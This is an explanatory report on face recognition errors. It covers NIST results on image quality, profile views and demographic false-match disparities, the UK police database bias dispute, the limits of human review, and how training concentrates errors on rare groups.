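The software may find the wrong face. Grother and colleagues looked at 1,839 pairs of photos that algorithms had scored as very similar, though they were supposedly of different people. In six pairs, the software had picked out a face on a T-shirt (Bob Marley's or Che Guevara's) instead of the wearer's. In another twelve, the same person was standing in the background of both portraits. Photographers can prevent these mistakes by checking what is in the frame.

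Even when the software finds the right face, its template may describe the face badly. When the head turns, one side of the face disappears and distances across the other side look shorter. A bright window behind someone leaves the face dark, and a lamp to one side adds shadows whose edges are not part of the face. Blur, low resolution and heavy compression remove the fine detail that distinguishes similar faces, while hair, hands and masks hide whole areas. The software cannot produce a template from some photos, and NIST then counts a search for an enrolled person as a miss.

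These conditions tend to lower the score when the software compares two photos of the same person. A low score can mean either that the photos show different people or that one photo is poor, and Grother and colleagues note that the algorithms are not designed to distinguish between the two. A low score at a border check therefore does not prove that the traveller is an impostor.

Poor images come from either the imaging system or the person being photographed, and the two need different remedies. The operator can fix bad lighting and bad cameras in advance by following the established standards for face photos. If the person looks away, pulls a face or has hair over their eyes, someone has to notice at the time and take another photo.

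### Mugshots, webcam photos and wild photos

NIST's 2019 test ran the same algorithms on several types of photo to measure how much the type matters. Many of the mugshots are 480 by 600 pixels, and most are close to frontal. The webcam photos are only 240 by 240 pixels and came from similar police operations, where staff pointed an inexpensive camera on a swiveling mount. Their most common faults are angled heads caused by the mount, low contrast caused by bright background lights, and poor detail caused by cheap lenses. The wild photos came from the internet and show faces turned in all directions, some as far as full profile.

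The table gives miss rates for eight algorithms, each from a different developer. As in the ageing table, "first place" results are counted regardless of score. The threshold here allows false alarms in one search in 100.

| Algorithm | Mugshot, first place | Webcam, first place | Wild, first place | Mugshot, threshold | Webcam, threshold | Wild, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cognitec-3 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
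| everai-3 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 6.0% | 35.7% |
| idemia-5 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.0% |
| microsoft-5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| nec-3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| ntechlab-6 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 5.9% | 38.1% |
| visionlabs-5 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 8.7% | 34.4% |
| yitu-4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |

Every algorithm missed webcam photos at two to five times the rate it missed mugshots. In NIST's police collection, 86% of the photos are mugshots and 14% are webcam photos. If searches had the same mix, visionlabs-5 would miss 0.61% of them, and webcam photos would account for about 44% of the misses. The lowest miss rate on webcam photos was yitu-4's 0.8%, and six of the eight algorithms did better than that on mugshots. A police station that uses webcams might therefore gain more from a better camera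 than from better software, although the people in the two sets of photos may also differ in ways that affect the results.

The order of the algorithms changes on wild photos. When the right person only had to rank first, nec-3 tied for the best result on mugshots but was the worst of the eight on wild photos, where it missed 8.8% and more than 70 other algorithms in the full test did better. The cause is unknown, because developers do not disclose their training photos. An earlier NEC algorithm, nec-0, missed 3.2% of mugshots in a gallery of 12 million people but 99.9% of wild photos. This suggests that the software could not process the wild photos at all, perhaps because NIST had cropped them tightly around the face.

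With the threshold, nec-3 was the best of the eight on mugshots and webcam photos but missed 38.0% of wild photos. That figure is probably too high. Grother and colleagues suspected that some people the test treated as unenrolled were in fact in the gallery. When an algorithm correctly finds such a person, the test counts a false alarm, and the tester has to raise the threshold to bring the false alarm rate down. If 1.5% of the supposedly unenrolled people were enrolled, the threshold would have to reject at least a third of those correct matches to reach a false alarm rate of 1%. It would then reject roughly a third of the correct matches in ordinary searches too, which is close to the share of wild photos that all eight algorithms missed.

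With a much looser threshold, which allowed false alarms in 20% of searches, nec-3 missed 7.4% of wild photos and microsoft-5 missed 1.9%. These figures and the first-place results are better evidence of how the algorithms handle wild photos, but they don't isolate the effect of the search photo. NIST compared wild photos with other wild photos, so both images in a pair could be poor. The webcam photos had the advantage of being compared with mugshots.

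### Matching side views to frontal portraits

Police forces have photographed people from the side for more than a century, because a second angle helps human examiners. Until recently, software could rarely match a side view to a frontal portrait. In 2018, NIST tested this by searching a gallery of 1.6 million frontal mugshots with 100,000 profile photos of enrolled people and 100,000 of people who were not enrolled. The threshold in the last column allows one false alarm in 500 searches.

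| Algorithm | Mugshot, first place | Profile, first place | Profile, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| microsoft-5 | 0.3% | 9% | 25% |
| everai-3 | 0.5% | 15% | 96% |
| ntechlab-6 | 0.6% | 21% | 53% |
| nec-3 | 0.3% | 27% | 60% |
| yitu-4 | 0.4% | 83% | 89% |
| idemia-5 | 1.1% | 94% | 97% |

These six algorithms are within one percentage point of each other on mugshots, but up to 85 points apart on profile photos. The yitu-4 algorithm, which had the lowest miss rate on webcam photos when the right person only had to rank first, failed on most profile photos. Ten of the 34 algorithms NIST listed missed more than 90% of them. NIST had not asked developers to support profile views, so this isn't a fair criticism of them, but a buyer looking at mugshot results would have had no warning. On profile photos, everai-3 usually ranked the right person first, but almost always with a score too low to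 pass the threshold, which is the same difference between ranking and scoring that appeared with ageing.

Developers have since worked on the problem. Biometric Update reported that in the February 2023 results, CloudWalk led on profile photos and SenseTime on webcam photos. NIST's one-to-one test now has a separate category for visa photos with the head turned at least 45 degrees. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that placed in the top ten in several categories but 14th, its lowest placing, in this one.

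By August 2026, the gaps in overall accuracy were narrowing and vendors had begun to compete on profile matching as well, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the one-to-many leaderboard. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, presents those results as evidence that accuracy has several dimensions. The miss rates from 2018 are therefore an outdated guide to what the best software can do, but old software often stays in use for years.

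In his June 2026 talk, Grother demonstrated the progress using photos of himself. He enrolled a portrait from 2004 among 12 million other people and searched with his other photos. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked him first with a high score when he searched with photos of his head turned by 50 and 60 degrees, and with one in sunglasses. Algorithms from 2026 did the same with a 90-degree side view from 2014, taken ten years after the portrait. Three photos remained difficult. With one, he ranked first but with a weak score. With another, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th. With the third, he did not appear in the top 50.

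### The capture envelope

Despite these results, Grother advises operators to rely on face recognition only within a "capture envelope", a range of conditions in which it can be expected to work. For the angle of the head he gives three limits:

| Movement | Limit in either direction |
|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 5° |
| Pitch (tipping up or down) | 5° |
| Roll (tilting towards a shoulder) | 8° |

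These limits are tight. Someone standing one metre from the camera and facing a point 9 cm to the side of the lens has already turned 5 degrees. The envelope also covers lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression, distortion, closed eyes and anything that hides the face, but he gives no limits for these.

A recommended limit of 5 degrees can be sensible even though software can recognise a face at 90. The demonstration at 90 degrees involved a single person and a few photos, so it shows that recognition is possible but doesn't give a miss rate. Every search was also for someone in the gallery, which can reveal misses but not how often turned heads lead to false alarms.

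Grother shows that misses and false matches both increase with yaw when the threshold stays the same. The increase in misses is easy to understand, because a turned face shares fewer visible features with a frontal one. The increase in false matches is more surprising, because one might expect the software to give a photo with less information about a face a low score against everybody.

A simplified example shows how low resolution can make two strangers match. Suppose the similarity score is the percentage of visible features that two faces share, and the threshold for a match is 60. A sharp photo shows 40 coarse features, such as the outline of the head, and 60 fine ones, such as the shape of the eyelids. Two strangers share 30 of the coarse features and 15 of the fine ones, so they score 45 and do not match. In a tiny photo, only the coarse features are visible. The strangers now share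 30 of 40 features, so they score 75 and match.

Something similar probably happens with real templates, although they are not lists of named features and the slides from the talk do not explain the cause. A neural network produces a template from any image it receives, even one with very little detail. If the network has seen few such images in training, their templates may mostly reflect what the images have in common, such as blur or the angle of the head. In one of Grother's examples, a face of 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a different person's face of 142 by 142 pixels. The smaller image has 768 pixels, about 1% as many as a webcam photo in the 2019 test. He advises operators to keep such images out of the network.

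Grother and colleagues found that some face recognition algorithms would produce many more false positives if an operator searched profile photos with a threshold chosen for frontal photos. They call this a vulnerability in an access control system, since an impostor might improve their chances of being accepted by turning their head.

A change of camera can also shift both error rates. A fixed threshold generally does not give the same false alarm rate under all conditions, though ideally it would. An operator who replaces the cameras, moves them to a brighter hall or starts accepting photos from phones therefore needs to measure the error rates again, even if the software and the threshold have not changed.

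### Screening photos with a quality score

One way to enforce limits on capture conditions is to have software score each photo's quality and reject those below a cut-off. Testers usually validate such scores by removing the lowest-scoring few per cent of photos and recalculating the miss rate for the rest. If 1% of photos would fail to match, removing the lowest-scoring 1% would eliminate every miss if the score were perfect, whereas with a useless score the miss rate would stay at 1% however many photos the tester removed.

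The following hypothetical example involves 100,000 people who are all enrolled, 1,000 of whom the system would miss without any screening.

| Photos refused | Refused photos that would have failed | Misses among accepted photos | Miss rate among accepted photos | People refused or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| Worst 1% | 300 | 700 | 0.71% | 1,700 |
| Worst 5% | 600 | 400 | 0.42% | 5,400 |
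| Worst 10% | 700 | 300 | 0.33% | 10,300 |

Refusing the worst-scoring 5% of photos cuts the miss rate by more than half, which makes the score useful by the usual test. But 4,400 of the 5,000 refused photos, or 88%, would have matched.

Better recognition makes this problem worse. Suppose a new algorithm misses only 100 of the 100,000 people, and all 100 have photos in the worst 5%. Screening out those photos would eliminate every miss, but 98% of the refusals would be unnecessary. With algorithms this accurate, we should expect some photos with poor scores to match correctly. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, have found that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

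A quality score is also limited because it describes one photo, while a match depends on two. An excellent new photo may still fail against a bad enrolled one or one taken 15 years earlier. No single score can be right for every algorithm, either. Side views should score very low for idemia-5, which missed 94% of them, but much higher for microsoft-5, which missed 9%. A score validated only against misses may also not prevent the false matches that tiny or turned faces can cause.

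The person at the camera also can't tell from a single number what to do differently. Separate measurements for each kind of defect are more helpful because they can be turned into instructions someone can follow, such as "turn to face the camera". *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) tests how well image-quality software detects specific defects.

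Some operators might want to use quality scores to decide which of a person's photos to keep. Grother and colleagues did not test this, but they did not expect it to help if the quality measure was imperfect and unvalidated.

### Taking the photo again

Screening does much less harm if the person is still in front of the camera. In the example above, refusing 5,000 photos delays each person by only a few seconds if nearly everyone passes on the second try. The same refusals are a serious problem if the system checks the photos overnight and asks people to come back.

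Retakes are most valuable at enrolment. If someone crosses a border 50 times on one passport, a bad photo at the gate affects one crossing, while a bad passport photo affects the same person at all 50.

A second photo will usually correct a blink or a turned head, but it usually won't help if there is a bright window behind the chair. An operator can find problems with the setup by recording how often photos have to be retaken at each camera. If most cameras reject 2% of photos and one rejects 15%, and they all photograph similar people, the cause is probably that camera's lighting or position. Without separate rates for each camera, staff may keep asking people to sit up straight when the problem is the lighting.

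Grother and colleagues also recommend taking high-resolution photos from the front and from other angles, for human examiners to use when the software is uncertain. A low-resolution copy is enough for the automated search. A side view that the matching software cannot use may still let an examiner decide whether two photos show the same person, because it shows the ear.

### Refusing the photo

Some people cannot produce an acceptable photo however many times they try, and for them a refusal has the same result as a miss. A person with a stiff neck may be unable to keep their head within 5 degrees of straight, and someone applying from home may have only an old phone and a dim room. The software may also reject every photo of someone with bandages or a facial difference.

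Whether the reported miss rate includes them depends on how the operator counts. NIST's method for photos that yield no template applies equally well to refusals. If F is the share of photos that the system cannot use or will not accept, and M is the miss rate among the rest, then:

overall miss rate = F + (1 − F) × M

If the worst 5% of photos are refused, the overall failure rate in the earlier example is 5% + 0.95 × 0.42%, or 5.4%. An operator who leaves out the refusals would report 0.42%. Strict screening can therefore improve the reported average while more people fail, and it removes from the figures the cases where failures are most concentrated. The false alarm rate also falls, because a photo that is never searched cannot match anyone.

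Grother and colleagues consider this way of counting correct for access control, where people want the system to recognise them. It is wrong for detecting visa fraud, because an applicant who has been refused under another name benefits from an unusable photo and may submit one on purpose. For visa applications, they advise treating a failure to produce a template as a false alarm, so that a member of staff investigates. Honest applicants with poor photos will then face extra checks, but so will applicants who submit unusable photos to avoid detection.

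A police investigator with a bad photo usually cannot ask for another, and must either search with it or not search at all. Not searching may leave a crime unsolved, but it may also protect an innocent person, since the person who most resembles a blurred face could be anyone in the gallery. The grainy picture that led to Christopher Gatlin's arrest was well outside the range of image quality in which face recognition works reliably.

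## False matches that fall on some groups more than others

A false match can happen even when both photos are excellent, because the software may rate two strangers' faces as similar. With most algorithms, this is far more likely in some groups of people than in others.

### Why one threshold gives different false match rates

Testers usually measure false matches by comparing strangers of the same sex, a similar age and the same region of birth, because the software is most likely to confuse such people. If an algorithm tends to score pairs of elderly Nigerian women higher than pairs of young Polish men, more of the women's scores will reach the threshold.

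The difference in typical scores between groups can be small. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and the threshold for a match is 4.

| Average score for two strangers in the group | False match rate | Compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32,000 | – |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 times as high |
| 1 | 1 in 740 | 43 times as high |

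The three curves overlap heavily, but the threshold is so far out that a small shift multiplies the number of scores above it.

NIST's page of current results, *FRTE Demographics*, says one possible reason for such a shift is that developers trained the algorithm on too few photos of the group. Some algorithms from China have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which is hard to explain if those faces are inherently more difficult to tell apart.

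Misses depend much more on photo quality than false matches do. An underexposed photo of someone with dark skin can cause a miss, and so can an overexposed photo of someone with fair skin. A camera that isn't adjusted for height can also cause one, because it photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. A better camera setup can fix these problems, but it will do little to prevent a false match between two well-lit portraits.

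Critics have faulted NIST for testing with photos that are better than those in real use. NIST replies that false match rates differ between groups even with good photos. Poor photos might make the differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully measured this effect yet.

### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

Much of the public debate began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

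These programs classified gender by choosing between two labels for a single photo, without comparing faces to recognise anyone. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, object that people have widely cited *Gender Shades* and a similar study as evidence against face recognition, which neither study tested. When Amazon made a similar objection in 2019, Buolamwini replied that a company whose software is biased on one face task is unlikely to be free of bias on the others.

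The 34.7% figure doesn't measure how often a face search fails, but it was a good reason to test face search. Grother and colleagues carried out their study partly for that reason. They found large differences between groups, though the pattern differed from what *Gender Shades* might lead people to expect. With police mugshots, black and white people had the lowest miss rates, and the big differences were in false matches.

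The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

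False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. With mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Rates were also higher among women, children and the elderly, although sex mattered less than race.

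Miss rates followed a different pattern, which changed with the type of photo. In mugshots, Asian people and American Indians had the highest miss rates. In the lower-quality border photos, the highest rates were generally among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Police take mugshots with a setup designed to work for people of all races, while border officers have less time and less control over the light.

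Most academic studies had overlooked these differences in false matches because they set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups had the same false match rate, and then compared the misses. Grother and colleagues point out that this hides how unequal the false match rates would be in a real system with a single threshold.

The results also varied between algorithms. A few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false alarms between groups, so face recognition does not have to produce large disparities.

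### False match rates in the current table

NIST now keeps a public table of these differences for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then measures the rate in 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses good frontal portraits of two people from the same group.

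In his June 2026 talk, Grother used an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 as an example. At the threshold for one in 33,000, its false match rates included:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. The Polish men's rate is about twice the overall figure, probably because the overall figure includes pairs who differ in sex, age or origin, and the algorithm hardly ever matches such pairs. Among men aged 20 to 35, for example, many combinations of countries on different continents had a false match rate of one in a million or less.

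This makes the overall rate a poor guide to security, because someone who wants to travel on a stolen passport will look for one whose owner resembles them. If a Nigerian woman of 70 uses the passport of another Nigerian woman of about the same age, the relevant false match rate is one in 72.

### Three ways to measure disparity

With 50 error rates for every algorithm, buyers need a summary. NIST's table includes several, and three of them are:

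- **Worst over best:** the highest group rate divided by the lowest.
- **Worst over mean:** the highest group rate divided by the average of all the group rates.
- **Gini coefficient:** the average gap between two groups, divided by twice the mean. Economists use it to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 as one group accounts for all the errors.

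The most unequal system by one of these measures may not be the most unequal by another. Suppose that three systems each average 10 false matches per million comparisons, with the following numbers in four groups.

| System | Group rates | Worst over best | Worst over mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 13, 13, 13 | **13** | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 25 | 5 | **2.5** | 0.50 |
| C | 2, 2, 18, 18 | 9 | 1.8 | **0.53** |

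System A has the highest ratio of worst to best, but only because one group's false match rate is unusually low. System B has the group with the highest rate in any of the three systems, which is reflected in its ratio of worst to mean. System C has the highest Gini coefficient because its rates differ greatly between two halves of the population. A buyer most concerned about the worst-treated group should avoid B, even though it has the lowest ratio of worst to best.

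The ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's is also very sensitive to small changes in the best rate. If the best group's rate fell from 1 to 0.1, system A's ratio would rise from 13 to 130, although nobody would be worse off. The ratio of the worst rate to the mean can understate the disparity, because a very high rate in one group also raises the mean. With four groups, this ratio can never exceed 4. NIST's table therefore also compares the worst rate with the geometric mean, which a single high rate affects less. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires this measure and the Gini coefficient.

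None of these measures shows how common false matches are. If every rate in the table were 100 times as high, all the ratios and Gini coefficients would stay the same. A buyer also needs to check the worst group's actual rate.

### False alarms in searches of a database

NIST says that even a false match rate of one in 10,000 matters because, in most searches, the rate is multiplied by the size of the gallery. It was answering some people who responded to the 2019 study by asking why anyone should care about a rate that low.

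NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between two women, one in ten million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not enrolled has about a 20% chance of a false alarm (20,000 × 0.00001), while a search for a man who is not enrolled has a 0.8% chance. In searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not enrolled, the system wrongly flags about 200 women and eight men. The average false alarm rate is 10.4%, which is not close to the rate for either sex.

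NIST's test of searches uses a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at borders and 858,098 good-quality search photos. It divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe). NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produces a false alarm.

In his talk, Grother presented results for 38 algorithms at this setting. One that he highlighted had a false alarm rate of about one in 16 for East Asian women, 31 times the rate for Eastern European women. Part of the difference comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many similar strangers to match. If the algorithm compares the search photo with each enrolled person separately, its false match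 rate for a single comparison is about nine times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women.

Conversely, when a gallery holds few people from a group, the group's false alarm rate can understate its false match rate. In one NIST example, West African women had 19 times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women, even though the gallery held only 10,675 West African women. The same adjustment for gallery numbers gives a false match rate about 50 times as high. If an operator later enrolled many more West African women, their false alarms would increase.

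Differences in false alarm rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. With one algorithm in NIST's slides, East Asian women had about 200 times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women, and about 40% of searches for unenrolled East Asian women returned someone. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Some developers adjust scores to the gallery or use search methods that do not compare the photo with every enrolled person, which can keep false alarms steady as the gallery grows. One-to-one results do not reliably predict how these algorithms behave in searches, so testers have to measure that directly.

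NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false alarm rate. This keeps false alarms low for every group but increases misses. In the bell curve example, the threshold would have to rise from 4 to 5 to give the third group the false match rate that the first group had at 4. If scores for two photos of the same person average 8, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the miss rate would rise from 0.4% to 2.3% for everyone. An operator could avoid much of this increase in misses by choosing an algorithm with smaller differences between groups.

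Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is searched. At an aircraft gate, almost everyone is a genuine passenger, so false alarms are rare whatever the threshold. At a stadium that checks tens of thousands of visitors against a watchlist, almost nobody is on the list, so nearly every visitor is at risk of a false alarm. A group with a high false alarm rate will then make up most of the people staff wrongly stop.

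### Twins

Identical twins, the extreme case of two people who look alike, make up about 0.7% of the US population, and fraternal twins another 2.4%, according to Grother. Photos of twins or other siblings can score as high as two photos of one person, so no threshold reliably separates siblings from true matches.

An average false match rate hardly reflects false matches between identical twins. A million Americans would include about 7,000 identical twins, or 3,500 pairs if both twins are always present. But a million people form about 500 billion pairs, so even falsely matching every pair of identical twins would add only seven in a billion to the rate.

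A false match between twins can be close to certain. Apple puts the chance of a random person unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

Twins matter more in searches. Suppose a database holds a tenth of the population, and the software always matches identical twins. If twins are no more likely than anyone else to be enrolled together, about 0.07% of searches for unenrolled people would return the person's twin. If an operator wanted a false alarm rate of 0.1%, twins alone would account for most of the false alarms allowed. Raising the threshold enough to exclude twins would also reject many correct matches. Grother suggests that people may do better than software on twins and siblings if the photos are good enough to show small differences.

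### The UK Police National Database

British police have used face search on the Police National Database for more than a decade. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photos. The search photos typically come from CCTV, phones, doorbells or social media. The algorithm comes from the German company Cognitec. A trained operator looks at the candidates it returns and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

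The Home Office and police bodies commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. The NPL measured how often searches returned the right person when that person was in the gallery, and how often they returned someone else when that person was not. It compared the results by race, age and sex, using a similar method and dataset to its 2023 test of the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

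At the setting that police used, searches found an enrolled person more than 99% of the time. The false alarm rates at a lower threshold setting were very uneven. The technology news site DIGIT reports them as follows:

| Group | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |

The false alarm rate for black people, 5.5%, was almost 140 times the rate for white people. The rate also differed greatly between black women and black men. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, gives a rate of 9.9% for black women. Since 5.5% is an average over both sexes, the rate for black men must have been well below that.

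The Home Office said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This phrase gives little idea of the hundredfold difference in false alarm rates between groups. If 80% of searches for unenrolled people were for white people, 10% for Asian people and 10% for black people, the average false alarm rate would be about 1%, but 97% of the false alarms would be for Asian or black people.

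#### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received the NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out in December 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

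The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost candidates were correct. If the NPL's false alarm rates applied to real searches, false alarms could explain only a small part of the drop, and most of the lost candidates would have been correct. But real searches often use worse photos than a laboratory test, and the Home Office and the police council would not say which threshold was in use. The police could have settled the question by checking how many in a sample of the lost candidates led to the right person.

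According to the police council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest as a result of these searches as of November 2025. This is weak evidence that the searches are safe, because forces may not always discover or report such a mistake. Wilding and Boffey also note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

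#### The replacement and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. This is an improvement, because police would no longer have to choose between useful searches and similar false alarm rates across groups. But it applies only at certain settings, which the Home Office says police can consider changing as a matter of operational policy. The pressure for more leads that reversed the 2024 decision could therefore return, and the false alarm rates would need measuring again after any change.

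The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, says they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. Some users had searched with blurred photos or photos that showed several faces.

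Earlier that month, the government had announced legislation and promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

Live face recognition, which police use to compare passers-by with a watchlist, has raised similar concerns. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

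### Human review

The Home Office defended the old algorithm mainly by saying that two people check every possible match before police act on it. Human review catches many false matches, but it is a weaker safeguard than this defence implies.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on the task that such reviewers perform. Participants saw a passport photo and eight similar faces that software had chosen from a large database, and had to decide whether any showed the same person. They made errors on more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups, so specialist training and experience can help.

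The software makes the task harder because it fills the candidate list with the strangers who most resemble the person in the search photo, whereas two people picked at random usually look quite different. The larger the gallery, the closer the resemblance is likely to be.

Reviewers also vary in ability. A 2018 study cited by Grother tested professional face examiners, fingerprint examiners, students and people with an exceptional memory for faces, and found a wide range of ability within every group. He considers software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar demographic group. People can still be better at ruling someone out, for example by noticing a small mark that appears in only one of the photos.

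Even a fairly good reviewer may leave the disparity between groups unchanged. If reviewers rejected 90% of the false alarms in every group, the share of searches that still produce a false match would fall, at the NPL's rates, from 0.04% to 0.004% for white people and from 5.5% to 0.55% for black people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but a black person's risk would still be almost 140 times a white person's. The ratio would grow if reviewers were worse at telling black faces apart. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy can depend on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photo.

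Human review matters most when the police set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates. Every search for someone who is not in the gallery then returns a full list of innocent people. The false alarm rate is 100% for every group, even if the rates differ when a threshold is used, so avoiding a false match depends on the people who check the list.

A second check adds little if it relies on the same resemblance as the first. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's surveillance video to his driving licence photo. Investigators then showed a line-up that included his photo to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked him out. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so it isn't surprising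 that someone who had seen the same video picked him too. Evidence of where he was at the time of the theft would have been a better check because it would not have depended on his face.

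## Why errors gather in particular kinds of case

NIST tests finished face recognition products, so it can show where they fail but usually only guess at how training led to the failures. Researchers who train their own models can change the training data and see which errors result. Most of this work uses classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled classes, such as X-rays with and without a disease.

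### Rare cases count for little in training

During training, a loss function scores how wrong the model is on each example. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. With n examples, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise:

(1/n) × sum over all examples of loss(θ, example)

Training minimizes the average loss, and a group's influence on that average depends on its share of the examples, as with the average error rate. Suppose that 1% of the examples are of a rare kind, and that a change to the model would cut their loss by 0.5 while raising the loss on every other example by 0.01. The change helps each rare case 50 times as much as it hurts each common one. But the rare cases lower the average by only 0.005 while the common ones raise it by 0.0099, so training will move away from the change.

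Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed this concentration of errors in Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds to test whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. When a strong penalty on large parameters stopped the model from memorising photos, it classified 97.6% of the training photos correctly, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group.

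Large neural networks can often fit every training example, including the rare ones. With the usual settings, the Waterbirds model classified every training photo correctly. On new photos, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It had apparently memorised the rare training photos without learning anything from them that applied to new photos.

### Cues that usually go with the right answer

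A model that uses only the background of Waterbirds images can be right about 95% of the time. Learning the birds' shapes would improve its answers only on the remaining 5%. Researchers call a cue like the background a spurious correlation or a shortcut.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate where such a model's errors would fall. If the background matches the bird in 95% of photos and the model follows the background 98% of the time, it will be wrong on 2% of the photos where the two match and 98% of those where they don't. Its average error rate is 6.8%, and 72% of its errors come from the 5% of photos with mismatched backgrounds.

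Models trained on text can also learn shortcuts. MultiNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. The paid workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" in contradictions, so a model can do well by looking for those words. Such a model tends to fail on contradictions that don't contain them.

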